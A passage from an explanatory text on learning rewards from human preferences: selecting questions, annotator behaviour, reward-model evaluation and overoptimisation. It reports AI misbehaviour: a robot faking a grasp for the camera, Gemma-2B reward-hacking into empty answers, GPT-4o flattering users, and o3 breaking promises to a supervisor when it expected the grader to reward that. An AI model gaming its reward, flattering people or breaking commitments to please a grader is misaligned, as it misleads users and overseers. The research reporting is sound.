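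where D is the margin of error of the estimated difference in reward. For the trips in the earlier example, A and B score 3 − 4 = −1, while C and D score 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. The score is positive only if the order is still uncertain.

Zhao and Jun's theoretical example has d pairs, each of which depends on a separate weight. One weight has a small value, e, and the rest are 1. The aim is to find the better option in every pair. G-optimal design spreads its questions almost evenly, so it needs on the order of d/e² answers. Their rule stops asking about a pair once it is clear which option is better, so it needs on the order of d + 1/e². With 100 pairs and e = 0.1, that is 10,000 answers compared with 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

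They also tested the rule on Anthropic's public dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless responses. A small language model, Gemma 2, turned the text into features, and the algorithm fitted only the weights on these features. Over 50 runs, the rule predicted held-out preferences better on average than random selection and four other rules. D-optimal design did well at first but then improved little.

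Learning was slow at first under a rule that always chose the pair closest to a tie, regardless of the margin of error. In a separate test on artificial data, this rule did much worse than the others because the closest pairs all concerned the same few features.

Melikidze and colleagues have a different aim. They want to produce a dataset for training language models as well as reward models. For each prompt, 30 open-weight models write a response. A set of small neural networks estimates the quality of each response, r, and the uncertainty of that estimate, σ. One of their two rules, DeltaUCB, picks the responses i and j with the largest plausible gap:

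maximise (rᵢ + βσᵢ) − (rⱼ − βσⱼ)

where β sets how much the uncertainty counts. The other, DRTS, draws random estimates from the plausible range, and pairs the response that comes out best in one draw with the one that comes out worst in another. A large language model then judges which response is better, and the networks learn from its answer.

The table shows how much each rule improved a reward model and a fine-tuned language model, with the language model's results averaged over four benchmarks. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.02 for the reward model and below 0.008 for the language model as noise.

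| Rule | Pair it selects | Language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax | The pair with the most uncertain comparison | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| DTS | Two responses that might each be the best | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| DRTS | One that might be the best and one that might be the worst | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | The largest plausible gap | +0.120 | +0.339 |
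| DeltaQwen | A large model's response and a small model's | +0.137 | +0.100 |

DeltaQwen, in the last row, accounts for much of the disagreement. It assumes, without collecting any judgments, that a response from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters is better than one from a version with 0.6 billion. This produced the best language model but by far the worst reward model.

The language model learned by direct preference optimisation, which makes the better response in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. Each pair is then a training example, and a clear one is useful even if everyone could have predicted the answer. A designer fitting a reward model instead needs answers that provide new information. Zhao and Jun want to know the order of every pair, so they have no reason to ask about one whose order is already clear.

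The different aims don't explain everything, though, because the two rules that favour large gaps also produced better reward models than random selection did. One reason may be that a moderately clear choice can be more informative than a close one, even in theory. If two trips differ only in length, by the 10 minutes in the earlier example, each answer provides Fisher information of 19.7 about the weight on minutes. With a difference of 24 minutes, 92% of people choose the shorter trip and the information rises to about 44, but it falls again for much larger differences.

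Another possible reason is that a language model's judgement of two almost equally good responses may be mostly noise. Neither study tested the other's rule, so the evidence doesn't show which rule would produce the better reward model under the same conditions.

### Whether selection beats random choice

Selecting questions seems to help when the reward is a weighted sum of a few features. In a driving simulator, Sadigh and colleagues found the right reward faster by selecting questions than by using methods that did not select them.

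For neural networks, the results depend on the rule used to select questions. For instance, the disagreement rule that Christiano and colleagues used did worse than random selection on some tasks.

A more recent comparison suggests that the selection rule was part of the problem. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) tried five ways of estimating a neural network's uncertainty on 12 simulated control tasks, with 60 questions per task. Information gain was the only selection rule that did at least as well as random choice with all five; disagreement between models did worse than random choice with at least one.

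A program generated these answers from a known reward. In another test, the answers came from many people, and none of the five methods predicted them well. Zhou and Biyik attribute this to differences between the people's preferences, since their method models everyone's preferences as those of a single person.

For language models, the two main studies reach opposite conclusions. Melikidze and colleagues found that models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by their rules outperformed models trained on 60,000 random pairs.

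This is a large saving, but more than half of the advantage over random selection in the table came from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges the responses. The reward model benefited less, and needed about 40,000 chosen pairs to match training on the full dataset without selection. With two other training methods, random selection also did well once the dataset was large. The saving applies only to judgements, because 30 models still have to answer every prompt.

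Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found no consistent benefit over random selection. They trained four small language models, with up to 7 billion parameters, on pairs of the models' responses. Their selection rule first picks the prompts on which the model is least certain what to write, then picks the pairs of responses to those prompts with the largest gap in the reward implied by the model's probabilities. Reward models and versions of GPT-5 acted as judges.

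With GPT-5 as the judge, the model trained on random pairs beat its starting version 55% of the time, and the model trained on selected pairs did so 49% of the time. Selection did better in some other combinations of model and judge, and worse in others. One cycle of choosing questions and training took 181 seconds with selection and 9 seconds without.

The only apparent benefit of selection was that Gemma-2B, a weak model, collapsed less often. In one collapse, a case of reward hacking, its average response shrank from 206 characters to nothing while the judge's approval rose. Training Gemma-2B on random pairs to avoid harmful responses lowered its accuracy on general benchmarks by an average of 10 percentage points with one judge and 12 with another. Training it on selected pairs hardly changed its accuracy.

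But the evidence that selection prevents collapse is weak. Each average comes from only three runs, and the results vary so much that one or two collapses could account for the difference. With a different model and dataset, random pairs did better, leading to an average gain of 1 point, while selected pairs led to an average loss of 9.

### What could explain the different results

Both studies selected pairs with large gaps, so the choice between close calls and clear differences can't be the whole explanation. But their candidate pools were very different. Melikidze and colleagues chose among responses from 30 models of very different quality, while Oh and colleagues chose among several responses from one model. If most pairs in a pool are about equally useful, even a perfect selection rule can't gain much.

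In the collision example, the benefit of selecting questions can depend heavily on the pool. Suppose the designer picks k at random between 0 and 10,000, and people make no mistakes. The average question then provides 0.82 bits and the best possible question provides 1 bit, so selection can increase the information per answer by at most about a fifth. If the range extends to 100,000, nine out of ten questions are useless, because the delay is worse than a collision under all four penalties. The average falls to 0.08 bits, and the best question is about 12 times as informative as a random one.

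The studies also estimated the gaps differently. Melikidze and colleagues used separate networks that learned from the judge's answers and allowed for uncertainty. Oh and colleagues used the reward implied by the language model they were training, without allowing for uncertainty. The training step shrinks as that model favours the better response more strongly, so their rule may have selected many pairs from which the model had little left to learn.

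Another explanation, from Oh and colleagues, is that the models learned most of what they need in earlier training, so almost any sample of pairs is enough to adjust their style. This may be true of general helpfulness, but it seems less likely for a specialised task or an unusual set of preferences. Neither study varied these conditions one at a time, so all three explanations remain guesses.

Both studies used AI judges, whose answers are easy to get, so 172 extra seconds of computing per cycle are hard to justify. If a doctor needs ten minutes to compare two treatment plans, that computing time is short by comparison, and a rule that saved even a few answers would be worth using.

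## Making questions that people can answer

The selection rules in the previous section allow for random mistakes but otherwise treat people's answers as evidence of the true utility. Random mistakes average out. If 10% of answers are wrong and the mistakes are independent, the majority of 25 answers is almost certainly right. But if all 25 people misjudge the options in the same way, collecting more answers makes the learner more confident in the error.

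### What each form of question reveals

Most of the questions so far have been choices between two options. The table compares this form with the main alternatives, using the delivery vehicle as the example.

| Form | What the person does | What the answer reveals | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Says whether an action is acceptable | Whether it is good enough, but not by how much | Low |
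| Pairwise choice | Picks the better of two trips | The order of the two | Low |
| Rating | Gives a trip a score | How good it is, on that person's own scale | Low to moderate |
| Ranking | Puts several trips in order | The order of every pair among them | Grows with the number of trips |
| Correction | Watches the vehicle and steps in | Where it went wrong and what to do instead | High, because someone has to keep watching |
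| Demonstration | Drives the route | A good trip among those the driver could have made | High, and the person has to be able to drive |

A ranking of four trips has 24 possible orders, so it can provide up to log₂ 24 ≈ 4.6 bits of information, while a choice between two trips provides at most 1 bit. But sorting four things can take five comparisons, so the person does about as much work as in five separate choices. Ratings show directly how much better one trip is than another, but one person's 7 may be another's 5, and a person's standards can drift over an afternoon.

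*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) compared several forms of feedback in simulations where a robot had to learn which side effects to avoid, such as breaking a vase on its way to a goal. The robot needed the fewest queries when it learned from corrections. Approval took many more, but worked considerably better when combined with corrections. Demonstrations were more useful before corrections when the robot was pushing a box, but after them when it was avoiding vases.

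Since nobody can know the best order in advance, their method chooses the form as it goes. It considers how much the robot has learned from each form, how much effort the form requires and how likely the person is to respond. It also gives a bonus to forms it has rarely tried. The method did as well as or better than the alternatives they tested. However, a program gave most of the feedback, and the method assumes that feedback is accurate.

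Asking people to choose between two actions worked poorly in this comparison, partly because of how the robot interpreted their choices. It labelled the chosen action acceptable and the other unacceptable, even when both were safe. A learner that used the Bradley–Terry model would have inferred only that the chosen action was probably better.

Demonstrating can also be physically tiring. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) compared 12 people who answered pairwise questions about a robot arm with 12 who had corrected an arm by moving it by hand. On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated the physical demand of answering questions at 3.8 and of moving the arm at 31.7. They rated overall workload at 17.4 for questions and 24.2 for moving the arm, but that difference could be due to chance in groups this small.

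### When the annotator can't see what matters

In 2017 OpenAI trained a robot to grasp objects by asking people which video clips looked better. *Learning from human preferences* reports that the robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, so that it looked as if it had grasped the object.

The annotators presumably answered honestly and consistently, but a real grasp and a fake one looked alike from that camera angle. Both therefore earned the same predicted reward, and the fake was probably easier to learn. More annotators or a better selection rule would not have solved the problem, because the view would have been just as misleading. OpenAI solved it by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. A second camera might also have worked.

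The designer of the delivery vehicle could make the same mistake by showing annotators only the view through the windscreen. If the vehicle forces a cyclist off the road while overtaking, the cyclist may already be out of view when it happens. The reward model then learns to reward close overtaking for saving time, with no penalty for the danger.

### Whether people judge the result or the decision

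Even an annotator who sees everything may not judge a clip by the sum of its rewards, as the usual method assumes. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call this sum the clip's partial return. They propose that people instead judge how good the decisions in the clip were. Their measure is the clip's regret, which is how much the expected return fell because of those decisions. If chance plays no part, it is

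regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards + V(end))

where V is the highest return the agent can still get from a given situation. The Bradley–Terry formula stays the same, except that the difference in regret takes the place of the difference in utility.

Suppose the delivery vehicle is 20 minutes from the customer, and an annotator compares two ten-minute clips. At the start of each clip, the vehicle can still earn 10 − 2 = 8 points, if we ignore collisions.

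| Clip | Sum of rewards | V(start) | V(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives towards the customer | −1 | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| Drives away from the customer | −1 | 8 | 7 | 2 |

Both clips lose 1 point for time, so the partial return model predicts that answers will split evenly. The regret model predicts that 88% of people will prefer the vehicle that drives towards the customer, which seems much closer to what people would do.

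The two models can also predict opposite answers. In an example from Knox and colleagues, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. In the other, a car escapes such a crash with only a scrape. The scrape is the only damage in either clip, so the partial return model predicts that people will prefer the first clip.

When luck is involved, the regret model scores a decision by its expected result. Someone who again compares a completed fast trip with a completed cautious one, and judges only the results, will probably prefer the fast trip, which is worth 1 point more. Someone who judges the decisions will count the 1% risk of a crash against the fast trip, even though no crash happened. The fast route's regret is 8.08 points, so the model predicts that 99.97% of answers will favour the cautious trip. These answers would lead the vehicle to the right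 route without any question about collisions, but only if the annotators know how risky each route is, which a single clip doesn't show.

To test the models, Knox and colleagues taught 50 people the rules of a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid and collected 1,812 of their choices between short clips. The average cross-entropy loss was 0.62 for the partial return model and 0.57 for the regret model, compared with 0.69 for guessing. The regret model fit better, but its loss means that it typically assigned a probability of only about 57% to the answers people actually gave. It also led to good policies more often than the partial return model when there were few answers to learn from, though both models led to good policies when there were many.

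Knox and colleagues also prove that even infinitely many answers based on partial return can leave the best policy undetermined. For example, if all clips are equally long, the answers can't rule out the bonus for time on the road that made the vehicle circle the block in an earlier example, because it adds the same amount to every clip's total. Answers based on regret can rule out the bonus, because it would make driving straight to the customer a bad decision.

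The learning algorithm also has to fit the kind of answer it receives. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge decisions but the algorithm treats their answers as if they had added up rewards. In the example with the two clips, the algorithm would assign a minute spent driving towards the customer 0.2 points more than a minute spent driving away. In fact each minute loses 0.1 points, and the 0.2 difference comes from where this customer lives. On a delivery in the other direction, the same values would steer the vehicle the wrong way.

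### Changing how people answer

A designer can try to get people to answer in the way the preference model assumes, rather than look for a model that fits their answers. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this in a similar delivery game. They first showed people each clip's partial return or regret. Answers then moved clearly towards the corresponding model, but a designer who could calculate these numbers would already know the reward.

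They then tried two methods that don't require knowing the reward. One was to teach people to calculate partial return or regret before they answered. With ten people per group, both kinds of training made the answers fit the intended model much better. Compared with untrained people's answers, those given after training in regret led to good policies more often, but those given after training in partial return did so less often. The researchers attribute the latter result to the fact that partial return can leave the best policy undetermined.

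Real annotators would have to learn the method on one task and apply it to another. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this, people trained in partial return kept using it in the new game, but training in regret no longer measurably affected how well people's answers fit the regret model. The researchers suspect fatigue, since regret is harder to calculate and people trained in it reported more trouble concentrating. There was also less room for improvement, because untrained people already judged largely by regret.

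The other method was to reword the question. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" produced a small but statistically significant shift towards partial return. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" moved answers towards regret, but with nine people per group, that shift could be chance. In a version of the game with random events, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider both the rewards in the clip and where the vehicle ended up. The only significant shift was towards regret, which they had not intended. A designer who rewords a question should test how the new wording affects answers.

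A simpler solution for the delivery vehicle is to ask annotators to choose between complete results, such as one collision in 1,000 trips or ten extra minutes on each trip. Because the results are complete and the collision rate is given, annotators don't have to guess what happens next or how risky a decision was. Knox and colleagues show that the two models make identical predictions if both clips start in the same situation, run to the end of the task and involve no chance, and this question comes close to meeting those conditions.

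### What the person was choosing between

The learner knows both options in a pairwise question, but with a demonstration or a correction it has to assume what else the person could have done. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches their eye, without noticing a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packets will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

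The usual assumption extends the Bradley–Terry model to more than two options:

P(c) = e^U(c) / (sum of e^U over all options)

What the learner infers depends on which options it includes in the sum. Suppose a driver who is new in town knows two equally safe roads to the customer, which take 30 and 40 minutes, and takes the faster one. The learner estimates whether the driver's utility for a minute on the road is −0.1 or +0.1, starting with equal probability on each. The table shows what it infers from the same trip under different assumptions.

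| Roads that the learner thinks the driver knew | Probability that the driver dislikes long trips |
|---|---|
| 30 and 40 minutes (correct) | 73% |
| 10, 20, 30 and 40 minutes | 27% |
| 10, 20 and 30 minutes | 12% |

In the last row, the driver seems to have picked the longest road available, so the learner infers the opposite of the truth. Adding the 40-minute road to the learner's list weakens that inference, because the list then includes a longer road that the driver didn't take.

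Freedman and colleagues found the same pattern in small simulated worlds with lava. Losses were largest when the robot's list included the best option, which the person didn't have, but left out some of the person's options. Regret then averaged 2.06 points, compared with 0.23 when the robot's list also contained all of the person's options. The median was zero, so a few large losses account for most of the 2.06. The researchers also prove that if the person would make the same choice from either list, confusing the two lists does no harm on average, because the cases where it helps offset the cases where it hurts.

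One suggestion is to assume that the person had many options, because a long list is less likely to leave out the bad ones. But the simulations drew most of the lists at random, so they don't show how often real people and robots differ in the harmful way. A more realistic test assumed that people who hear the word "goal" consider only paths that end at the goal. The best path avoided the lava and never reached the goal, so the robot misread the demonstration and did worse.

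A pairwise question avoids most of this. But if an annotator reads only the first paragraph of each of two long answers, the learner will still attribute the choice to everything that differs between the full answers.

### Telling people what to look at

People who teach a robot usually focus more on some features than on others. Someone showing a robot arm how to carry a mug of coffee may keep the mug upright and away from a laptop, but forget to keep it away from a person sitting nearby. The demonstrations then contain misleading evidence about how far the mug should be from the person. Standard active learning starts from this evidence and has to use its first questions to correct for it.

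Merker, Walker and Bobu, whose workload figures appear above, developed a method that uses the gap in the teaching to choose the questions:

1. A statistical test looks at how features vary across the demonstrations and identifies those that the person neglected. A language model votes ten times on whether each feature is relevant at all, to rule out features such as the distance to an apple on the table.
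2. The robot revises its beliefs about the weights. It keeps what it learned about the features that the person taught well, but treats any weight on a neglected feature as equally plausible. For irrelevant features, it assumes a weight close to zero.
3. It asks the questions with the highest information gain. Because most of the uncertainty now concerns the neglected features, these questions compare trajectories that differ in them.
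4. It tells the person which feature it is unsure about and asks them to focus on that feature.

Merker and colleagues first tested the method in two simulated scenes, one with the coffee and one in which the arm carried a sharp utensil past a stove and a person. Simulated teachers neglected one or two of the four relevant features. Without the hint in step 4, the method scored 13.0% higher on average than standard active learning after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in one of 20 set-ups, where the teacher had neglected both the distance to the person and whether the utensil pointed at them.

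The hint had mixed results in simulation. The robot assumes that people follow it completely, so it gives every other feature an attention of zero:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a₁w₁Δx₁ + a₂w₂Δx₂ + …))

Here, a is the attention a person gives to a feature, w is the feature's weight, and Δx is the difference between the options. When the teacher had neglected only one feature, the score rose over the first few questions and then fell again. The robot learned from the answers that distance to the person matters, but not how much of that distance people would give up to keep the mug away from the laptop.

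The same hint would ruin the best question about the delivery vehicle, which is useful because it makes people weigh a collision against time. Annotators who focus only on collisions will accept any delay to avoid a collision, whether it is one minute or a hundred.

Merker and colleagues then tested the method with 12 people in the coffee scene. Each person answered 20 questions in each of four conditions, with or without the revised beliefs and with or without the hint. The revised beliefs and the hint each significantly improved the learned reward, by about the same amount, and using both together worked best.

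The hint also made answering easier. People's workload ratings fell from 24.7 to 17.6 with the original beliefs and from 25.1 to 17.2 with the revised ones. They also found it easier to choose and understood better what the questions were for. However, they did not feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn, and no condition was a clear favourite when they ranked all four.

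Some participants felt constrained. One wasn't sure how much priority the named feature should have over the others, and another liked deciding how to balance the features. If such a person ignores the named feature and chooses a trajectory because it keeps the mug upright, the robot will wrongly attribute the choice to the named feature.

People can also follow the hint too readily. If the robot had asked about the apple, a cooperative participant might have picked the trajectory that stayed further away from it, and the robot would have learned that apples matter. The study couldn't detect this because the researchers told participants what the robot should achieve, and the robot always asked about a feature that mattered and that the simulated teacher had neglected. In practice, the first step can pick the wrong feature.

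Merker and colleagues suggest drawing the person's attention to more features as the robot becomes surer of the neglected feature. A designer could also ask some of the questions without the hint. If people answer very differently than when they see the hint, it is affecting what they say they want and not just helping them concentrate.

### Whom to ask

People also disagree with each other. Even the two BIRD raters, who worked on the same study, agreed only moderately on which movements looked natural. One explanation is that some people answer more carefully than others. Liu and colleagues describe a common model of this that gives each annotator a reliability factor, which works like the attention factor described earlier. When people compare the completed fast and cautious trips, one answer from an annotator with a factor of 1 gives as much information about the value of a minute as about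 3.3 answers from an annotator with a factor of 0.5. An expert with a factor of 1 who charges twice as much as the less careful annotator therefore still provides more information per dollar.

The selection rule can therefore choose the question and the annotator together. Liu and colleagues note that one reliability factor per person may be too simple, because someone can be reliable about medical questions and careless about poetry.

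In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025), annotators say whether an action was right or wrong. If an annotator is correct 90% of the time, their approval multiplies the odds that the action is right by 0.9/0.1 = 9. For an annotator who is correct 60% of the time, the factor is only 1.5. If an annotator is correct 30% of the time, their approval counts as evidence against the action. The designer usually doesn't know in advance how accurate each annotator is, so the method estimates this while the agent learns.

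In a simplified Pac-Man game, an agent that assumed 80% reliability did poorly when the simulated annotator's true reliability was much lower. An agent that estimated the reliability did well at every reliability level, though not as well as one given the correct figure from the start. But the estimating agent also received the game's own reward, so it could check the annotators' answers against that. A designer who has only people's answers must judge reliability mainly by how often people agree, which makes unusual but sincere preferences look like mistakes.

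The disagreement about the pedestrian square is of this kind. Suppose that 80% of the annotators are passengers, who gain 0.8 points from the shortcut, and 20% are residents, who lose 5. The average effect is 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.36 points, so the shortcut does more harm than good. But passengers prefer it in 69% of their answers and residents in almost none of theirs, so it is preferred in 55% of all answers. A single Bradley–Terry model fitted to these answers gives the shortcut a value of +0.21, so the vehicle would take it.

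More answers from the same mix of people would only make the estimate of +0.21 more precise. Fitting a separate reward for each group would reveal the conflict but not settle it. As Liu and colleagues point out, someone first has to decide whether to estimate an average utility, one for each group, one for each person, or a compromise acceptable to all.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

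On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

One of OpenAI's changes added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, as the software developer Simon Willison highlighted when OpenAI published its account. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that the changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal.

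A thumbs-up is approval that people give right after reading a response. If someone writes in anger that they want to quit their job, an enthusiastic reply may please them that evening, whatever they think of it a month later. OpenAI said in its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The clip of the car speeding towards the wall has the same flaw, because it ends before the damage is done.

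OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, so we can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the buttons.

*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers found the model slightly "off" before its release. They had been told to focus on tone and style, and their instructions did not explicitly mention sycophancy. OpenAI released the model anyway because users had responded well in A/B tests, in which some people get the new version and others the old one. But if users like being flattered, these tests will favour the more flattering model.

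## Checking the learned reward and deciding what to ask next

To check a reward model, developers usually set some answers aside, fit the model to the rest and count how many of the held-out answers it predicts correctly. Even 95% accuracy on this test only applies to behaviour from the candidate pool. Training moves the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highest, which may be behaviour that the pool hardly contains.

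### Why a small average error can cost a lot

Suppose the delivery vehicle's reward model is correct except that it has no penalty for crossing the pedestrian square. In the pool, 1 trip in 500 crosses the square and the rest take the cautious route. Each crossing scores 5 points too high, so the average error is 5/500 = 0.01 points per trip. Only about 0.4% of random pairs include a crossing, so the error lowers accuracy on held-out answers by at most 0.4 percentage points. But the vehicle trained with this reward model crosses the square on every trip, and its regret is 4.2 points.

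The uniform error bound doesn't help much here, because the error on a crossing is large. A bound that uses the average error has to take into account how rare the policy's behaviour is in the pool. Let ε be the average size of the error in the pool, and let C(A) be the largest factor by which policy A makes any trajectory more common than it is there. The average error over A's own trajectories is then at most C(A) × ε. If A is the best policy under the learned reward and B is the truly best one, the same three-line argument as for the uniform bound gives

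regret ≤ (C(A) + C(B)) × ε

C is 500 for the shortcut and about 1 for the cautious route, so regret is at most 501 × 0.01 = 5.01 points.

For a given pool, a small enough average error therefore guarantees low regret. In this example, an average error below 0.002 points would keep regret under 1 point. But no average error is small enough to guarantee low regret for every pool. If only 1 trip in 50,000 crosses the square, the average error falls to 0.0001 points, but the vehicle still takes the shortcut and loses 4.2 points. If no trip crosses the square, the average error is zero and the vehicle loses the same amount.

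This assumes that training finds the policy with the highest learned reward, however unusual its behaviour. Developers of language models usually add the divergence penalty described earlier, with weight τ. The best policy under that objective multiplies the starting model's probability of each response by e^(reward/τ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* that this exponential can amplify mild errors where the reward is high. A small prediction error on the starting model's responses therefore doesn't ensure that the trained model is good.

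The table applies the formula to a vehicle that initially crosses the square on 1 trip in 500, and it treats each route as a single option with its expected score.

| Penalty weight τ | Trips across the square | Predicted reward | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.2% | 5.99 | 5.98 |
| 1 | 0.4% | 5.99 | 5.97 |
| 0.2 | 10% | 6.07 | 5.57 |
| 0.1 | 86% | 6.68 | 2.39 |
| 0.05 | almost 100% | 6.79 | 1.79 |

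The reward model, and so its accuracy on held-out answers, is the same in every row.

### How well accuracy predicts the result

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts its usefulness in practice. They made ten reward models by flipping different shares of the answers in the training data. They treated each model in turn as the truth and the other nine as imperfect copies, then compared each copy's accuracy with how much true improvement a language model gained from it.

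The rank correlation between the two was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling, in which the reward model picks the best of several responses, and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. So accuracy is worth measuring, but reward models with similar accuracy led to quite different results.

The choice of test questions also mattered. For the same annotation budget, accuracy predicted the result better when the test included more responses per prompt. The most useful test pairs compared a top response with a middling one for reinforcement learning, and a middling response with a poor one for best-of-n. Wen and colleagues suggest that this is because reinforcement learning optimizes the model further, so the reward model has to be accurate on better responses.

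*RewardBench 2* (2025) found more support for accuracy as a measure of reward models. Its benchmark scores strongly predicted results for best-of-n sampling. Results for reinforcement learning also depended on whether the reward model and the policy came from the same model family.

Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the differences in reward. A reward model can rank every response correctly but give almost the same score to all the responses the starting model is likely to produce, which gives training little signal. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that, for this reason, a perfectly accurate reward model can improve a policy much more slowly than one that ranks most pairs incorrectly.

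### True reward that rises and then falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the classic experiment on optimising a reward model too far. Because human answers are expensive, the researchers replaced them with the output of a reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of responses, then fitted smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to the results. Finally, they optimised a language model against the small reward models and scored its responses with the large one.

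The large model's score first rose and then fell, while the small models' scores kept rising. If d is the square root of the divergence from the starting model, the true gain was close to

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, best-of-n reaches its highest true gain, 1 point, at d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 responses. At d = 4 the gain is gone. Gao and colleagues worked out the formula for best-of-n from tests with up to 1,000 responses, and it also predicted the results with 60,000.

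Random noise alone can't explain the fall in true reward. Suppose the learned reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Then, on average, the true reward rises half as much as the learned reward and never falls. Gao and colleagues think the fall happens mainly because the policy leaves the region that the training data covered. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

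Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that skip the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula describing it in reinforcement learning also fits methods such as direct preference optimisation.

Gao and colleagues found that reward models fitted to fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, and that more comparisons raised the true score. But they found no clear formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, now provide one. They prove that the true gain is at most

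σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here K is the divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the standard deviation of the true reward across responses, and p is the share of all responses that are suitable for a given prompt. The logarithm appears because the highest number drawn from a bell curve keeps growing as you draw more numbers, but very slowly.

A designer can use the formula to decide how far to let the policy move. Aouad and colleagues recommend a divergence of roughly ln(pM), since a smaller one wastes some of the answers and a larger one risks overoptimisation. Collecting ten times as many answers therefore raises the recommended divergence by only about 2.3.

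They tested the formula with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, again using a large reward model instead of people. For the smallest reward model, the square root of ln M explained 99% of the variation in the highest true gain, while a straight line in M explained 57%. Plain ln M fitted almost as well as its square root, so the exact shape is uncertain, but both curves flatten quickly.

The proof assumes that whoever picks the pairs knows nothing about the rewards, and that knowing one response's reward doesn't help predict another's. Well-chosen questions might therefore do better, but the researchers leave this open. Both experiments also treat the answers as correct by definition, so they can't detect the kind of error that led OpenAI's robot hand to fake a grasp.

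### Features that merely accompany good behaviour

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) give striking examples of accurate reward models that lead to bad policies. They fitted reward models to 52,326 comparisons in three simulated robot tasks. A program with access to the true reward answered them all correctly.

| Task | Accuracy on test pairs | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
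|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, the robot in the training data nearly always approached the patient's mouth from the front, so moving the spoon backwards towards the head was correlated with success. The reward model learned to reward that movement instead of closeness to the mouth, and the robot earned even more reward by moving the spoon behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, high speed was slightly more common in good trajectories, and the trained arm spun in circles.

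The learned reward scored these policies higher than policies trained on the true reward, so the learning algorithm did not cause the problem. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) compares the problem to CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always on the right and agents learn to run right instead of looking for the coin.

Tien and colleagues found several factors that worsen the confusion. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the reaching policy. Random errors in the answers damaged policies even when accuracy on the test pairs stayed high. When the reward model for the feeding task received no information about the food, success fell from 97% to 4% because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without that information. The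 reward model therefore needs information about what people are judging, even if the policy doesn't.

### Models that learn to please their grader

A capable language model may learn a more general strategy than preferring long answers, which is to work out what its grader rewards and do that. Such a model is hard to recognise because it behaves well whenever the grader rewards good behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI mentioned earlier.

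The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs about the grader. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents saying that the grader rewards completing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with the roles reversed. They then made both copies choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete the task.

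With an early version of OpenAI's o3 from the training run, the first copy broke the promise 40% of the time and the second 24%. With a version from late in the run, the rates were 87% and 9%. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so these figures don't describe a finished product. But the change suggests that reinforcement learning made the model's behavior depend more on its estimate of what the grader would reward.

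Choosing questions is difficult because a comparison reveals only which behaviour people prefer. If a model behaves well because it predicts that a grader will approve, annotators will rightly prefer its behaviour, but their answers won't show how it would behave with a different grader or no grader.

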